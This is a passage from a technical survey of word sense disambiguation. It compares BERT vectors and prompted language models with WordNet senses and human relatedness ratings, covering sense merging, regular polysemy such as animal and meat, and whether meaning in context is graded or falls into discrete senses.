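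This doesn't mean the systems match people, because agreement between two annotators is usually lower than the accuracy of either. If two annotators are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent and never the same, they agree only 64% of the time. Under the same assumptions, 80% agreement implies that each is about 89% accurate. The human score of 91.3 mentioned earlier is slightly higher.

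People find fine sense distinctions difficult. In *Making fine-grained and coarse-grained sense distinctions, both manually and automatically*, Palmer, Dang and Fellbaum examined disagreements over English verbs and described a persistent problem in finding consistent criteria. Brown, Rood and Palmer asked whether annotators are unreliable because there are too many senses or because the senses are too close. The distinction matters because showing annotators fewer senses at a time should help with the first problem, while merging senses should help with the second.

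WordNet's distinctions can't be mostly arbitrary, because the best prompted models choose the right sense about 95% of the time on the version of the standard collection that Philippov and colleagues corrected in 2026. The corrections may have removed some of the most doubtful items. Memorised test answers could also raise the score, but GPT-4o did slightly better on newly collected sentences than on the standard collection. The sentence and the definitions together therefore seem to be enough to identify the sense in most cases. A read-out that scores 75 misses much of this information, although it can use the definitions only if someone builds them into its sense vectors.

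### What merging senses changes

If most errors are near misses, merging similar senses should remove most of the errors. The table gives Loureiro and colleagues' results for each part of speech after merging senses by subject area, as described earlier. The last two columns are calculated from their scores.

| Part of speech | BERT-large, all senses | BERT-large, merged | Most frequent sense, all senses | Most frequent sense, merged | BERT-large errors removed | Most-frequent-sense errors removed |
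|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 75.1 | 83.7 | 67.6 | 77.0 | 35% | 29% |
| Verbs | 63.2 | 76.6 | 49.6 | 67.2 | 36% | 35% |
| Adjectives | 79.5 | 85.4 | 73.1 | 82.0 | 29% | 33% |
| Adverbs | 85.3 | 94.2 | 80.5 | 92.9 | 61% | 64% |

Verbs gain the most points from merging senses, but merging removes only about a third of their errors, the same share as for nouns. It also removes about the same share of errors from the most-frequent-sense baseline. A wrong answer may count as correct after merging just because many of the word's senses belong to one subject area. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that BERT's wrong answers are especially close to the right ones.

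Subject areas also suit verbs poorly. Loureiro and colleagues point out that the merged inventory puts some of the twelve motion senses of "run" into different areas, though arguably they all belong together. So some near misses still count as errors. A grouping designed for verbs might remove more of these errors.

### Vector distances and human judgments

A dictionary treats two uses as either the same sense or different senses. Several studies instead asked people how related the uses are and compared their answers with distances between vectors.

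Nair and colleagues gave students a definition and an example sentence for each sense of a word, and asked them to arrange the senses on a screen with related ones close together. The researchers then compared the distances on the screen with the cosines between BERT's average vectors for the senses.

*RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021) has four short sentences for each word, which usually differ in only one other word, as in "He saw a furry bat" and "He saw a wooden bat". 77 participants rated how related the word's uses were, from totally unrelated to the same meaning. *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words* (Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott, 2024) repeats this in Spanish with 131 participants, using pairs such as "aceite de oliva" (olive oil) and "aceite de motor" (motor oil).

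For *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021), Haber and Poesio collected similarity ratings for 28 nouns with related senses. A few of these nouns also have an unrelated meaning.

| Study | Words | Model | Correlation between model and people | Correlation between one person and the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues | 32 English nouns and verbs | BERT-base | 0.57 | – |
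| Trott and Bergen | 112 English nouns and verbs | BERT | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Rivière and colleagues | 102 Spanish nouns | BETO, a Spanish BERT | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Haber and Poesio | 28 English nouns | BERT-large | 0.69 | – |

The first three studies used rank correlations, while Haber and Poesio measured how well a straight line fits the data. Their result is also higher because it includes unrelated meanings, which people rate very low. An earlier version of their study, which used fewer words and BERT-base, found a correlation of only 0.21.

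One person's ratings contain more noise than an average over many people, so a good model could match the average better than any individual does and exceed the human ceiling in the last column. The models may therefore fall short of what is possible by more than the 0.16 and 0.21 that separate them from that ceiling.

#### What the distances miss

In *RAW-C*, distances from BERT and ELMo together explained 37% of the variation in average ratings. Two facts from dictionaries, whether the uses share a sense and whether the word is a homonym, explained 66%. Adding the distances to these facts raised the figure to 71%. In Spanish, BETO's distances explained 36%, the same-sense label explained 61%, and the two together explained 66%.

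Cosine distance therefore misses much of a distinction that dictionaries and readers make. But the researchers chose clearly different senses and wrote sentences to highlight the differences, so these results don't show that all 41 senses of "run" are distinct.

Both studies also report that cosine distance understates how related people find uses of the same sense and overstates how related they find different senses. In English, the overstatement mainly affects homonyms. These errors are not very informative, because a measure with no information about meaning would make them too. It would predict the average rating for every pair, which is too low for same-sense pairs and too high for the others.

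Rivière and colleagues found the same pattern in all 12 models they tested. Larger models tended to do better, but none predicted the average ratings as well as individual participants did. The models' fit improved when the researchers added a full stop to each sentence. A full stop doesn't change the meaning of "aceite", so some of the variation in these vectors comes from something other than the word's meaning.

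Some of what the read-out misses may come from physical experience. *RAW-C*'s sentences also have ratings of how strongly each use of a word involves sensory perception and bodily action. *Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms* (2022) reports that differences in these ratings helped predict people's judgments of how related two uses are, even after accounting for the distances between BERT's vectors and the dictionary labels. But the study tested only these distances, so a trained probe might still recover some of this information from the vectors.

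#### Verbs and confusable senses

Although verbs are harder to disambiguate, Nair and colleagues found that BERT's distances matched human judgments at least as well for verbs (0.62) as for nouns (0.49). This suggests that verbs score poorly because their senses are close together, rather than because BERT arranges them badly. The match was worse for words with high sense entropy (0.35) than for the rest (0.57).

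The rate at which the probes confused two senses correlated more strongly with human judgments of relatedness (0.65) than cosine did (0.52 for the same senses). Probes thus tend to confuse senses that people consider related. The probes were trained on sense labels, which may explain part of their advantage over cosine.

### Regular polysemy

"Chicken" can mean an animal or its meat, and so can "lamb" and "lobster". Linguists call this regular polysemy because many words have the same pair of related meanings. *Systematic word meta-sense extension* (2023) defines a pair of categories, such as animal and food, as systematic if a large set of words has a sense in each.

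Haber and Poesio chose nouns of this kind, including "newspaper", which can mean an organisation ("fired its editor"), an object ("got wet from the rain") or its content ("wasn't very interesting"). These are the average scores, on a scale where 1 means identical:

| Two uses with | Human similarity rating | BERT-large cosine |
|---|---|---|
| The same sense | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Different but related senses | 0.73 | 0.84 |
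| Unrelated meanings | 0.17 | 0.64 |

In people's judgments, a change to a related sense lowers similarity about a fifth as much as a change to an unrelated meaning. For BERT it is about a sixth, so BERT's proportions are roughly right. But the change to a related sense lowers the cosine by only 0.04, and differences between sentences can easily outweigh that. Garí Soler and Apidianaki found that same-sense uses of an ambiguous word vary more than uses of a one-sense word, which makes this more likely.

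Some regular shifts in meaning are easier to read from the vectors than others. When Haber and Poesio clustered BERT's vectors, the groups matched the senses well for words that can mean an animal or its meat, and for words that can mean a meal or the event at which people eat it. The groups were consistently wrong for words such as "beer", which can mean the drink or its glass or bottle.

If a shift in meaning is the same for many words, the vectors might shift in the same direction too:

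**v**(lobster, meat) − **v**(lobster, animal) ≈ **v**(chicken, meat) − **v**(chicken, animal)

*Probing the Representational Structure of Regular Polysemy via Sense Analogy Questions* (Li and Armstrong, 2024) tested whether BERT's vectors support analogies of this kind. Instead of relying on subtraction alone, it used LRCos, which combines a classifier's estimate that a candidate belongs to the target category with the candidate's cosine to the starting word. Both parts mattered, and a modified version could raise accuracy by 10%. An earlier report, *Probing the Representational Structure of Regular Polysemy*, found that BERT was sensitive to what the words of one type have in common, and that this shared structure differed between types.

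Ordinary matching compares a word only with that word's own senses, so it ignores this shared structure. A shared shift might supply missing sense vectors. For instance, if "lobster" had no labelled example as food, we could estimate its food vector by adding the animal-to-food shift from "chicken" to the animal vector for "lobster".

Readers may barely notice such shifts. In a detection experiment, *Regular polysemy and novel word-sense identification* found that new senses stood out less when they followed a more regular pattern. New metaphorical senses stood out more than new senses based on a direct association, such as an animal and its meat. This could explain why people rated related senses as fairly similar in Haber and Poesio's study but gave a wide range of ratings in *RAW-C*. Haber and Poesio note that *RAW-C* includes many metaphors and compounds such as "ice cone" and "traffic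 cone".

### Graded meaning or discrete senses

Meaning in context may vary by degrees, in which case a single sense label is the wrong target. Trott and Bergen found that distances between vectors helped predict people's ratings even after controlling for dictionary labels, so people evidently notice differences that the labels leave out.

*RAW-C* concerns pairs of uses, but a single use can also fit several senses. In *What Do Graded Decisions Tell Us about Verb Uses*, people rated how well verb uses fitted the patterns in a dictionary and also had to choose one best pattern for each use. The paper examines cases in which a person rated a rejected pattern at least as high as the chosen one. If only the chosen pattern counted as correct, a system that picked the other would get no credit.

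In *Making Sense About Sense*, Ide and Wilks (2011) object to fine sense distinctions but not to discrete labels. They argue that lexicographers divide senses finely for human readers, while language processing needs distinctions at roughly the level of homographs, which are separate dictionary entries with the same spelling. They also discuss evidence that some historically related senses are as distinct as homographs.

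One reason to keep sense labels is that many applications require a choice between senses. To translate "fish" into Spanish, a system normally has to choose between "pez" for the live animal and "pescado" for the food. Navigli argues that labels also help find errors. A translation system can score well overall while regularly mistranslating less common senses, and testing with labels makes it possible to identify them. He also wants tests in which models explain a meaning freely, because tests with a fixed list of senses can underestimate their ability.

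Different tasks may need different levels of detail. Palmer, Babko-Malaya and Dang propose a three-level hierarchy of senses in *Different Sense Granularities for Different Applications*, so tasks that don't need fine distinctions can use broader, more reliable ones.

People may represent word meanings both as distinct senses and as positions in a continuous space. Trott and Bergen (2023) tested competing accounts in two behavioural experiments, using language models to measure distance, and a combination of the two explained the results best. On this account, "bat" has two separate meanings, but uses of either one can still differ by degrees.

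The two explanations for the read-out's errors make different predictions:

| Question | If the dictionary divides a continuum | If the read-out misses real categories |
|---|---|---|
| Which senses does it confuse? | Those that people find most related | Clearly different senses as well |
| Do people agree on the items it gets wrong? | Often not | Usually |
| What happens when close senses are merged? | Most errors disappear | Many errors remain |
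| Does a better reader of the sentence score higher? | Only slightly | Much higher |

The confusions that Nair and colleagues measured fit the explanation that related senses lie on a continuum. The errors left after merging, and the 95% score that Philippov and colleagues report for prompted models on their corrected test set, fit the explanation that the read-out misses real categories. The missed categories therefore seem to be the larger problem on WordNet overall, though the continuum explains examples such as "watch" well.

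Even a strong model like GPT-4o makes serious errors as well as debatable ones. It scored 82.3, and according to Navigli, it would nearly match the human score of 91.3 if it avoided mistakes that a professional would be unlikely to make. Those mistakes must therefore account for about half of its errors.

A more direct test would have people rate how well every candidate sense fits each test sentence. If the read-out's errors occurred mostly where two senses got similar ratings, the dictionary would be the main cause. If errors were just as common where people clearly preferred one sense, the cause would be the vectors or the matching rule.
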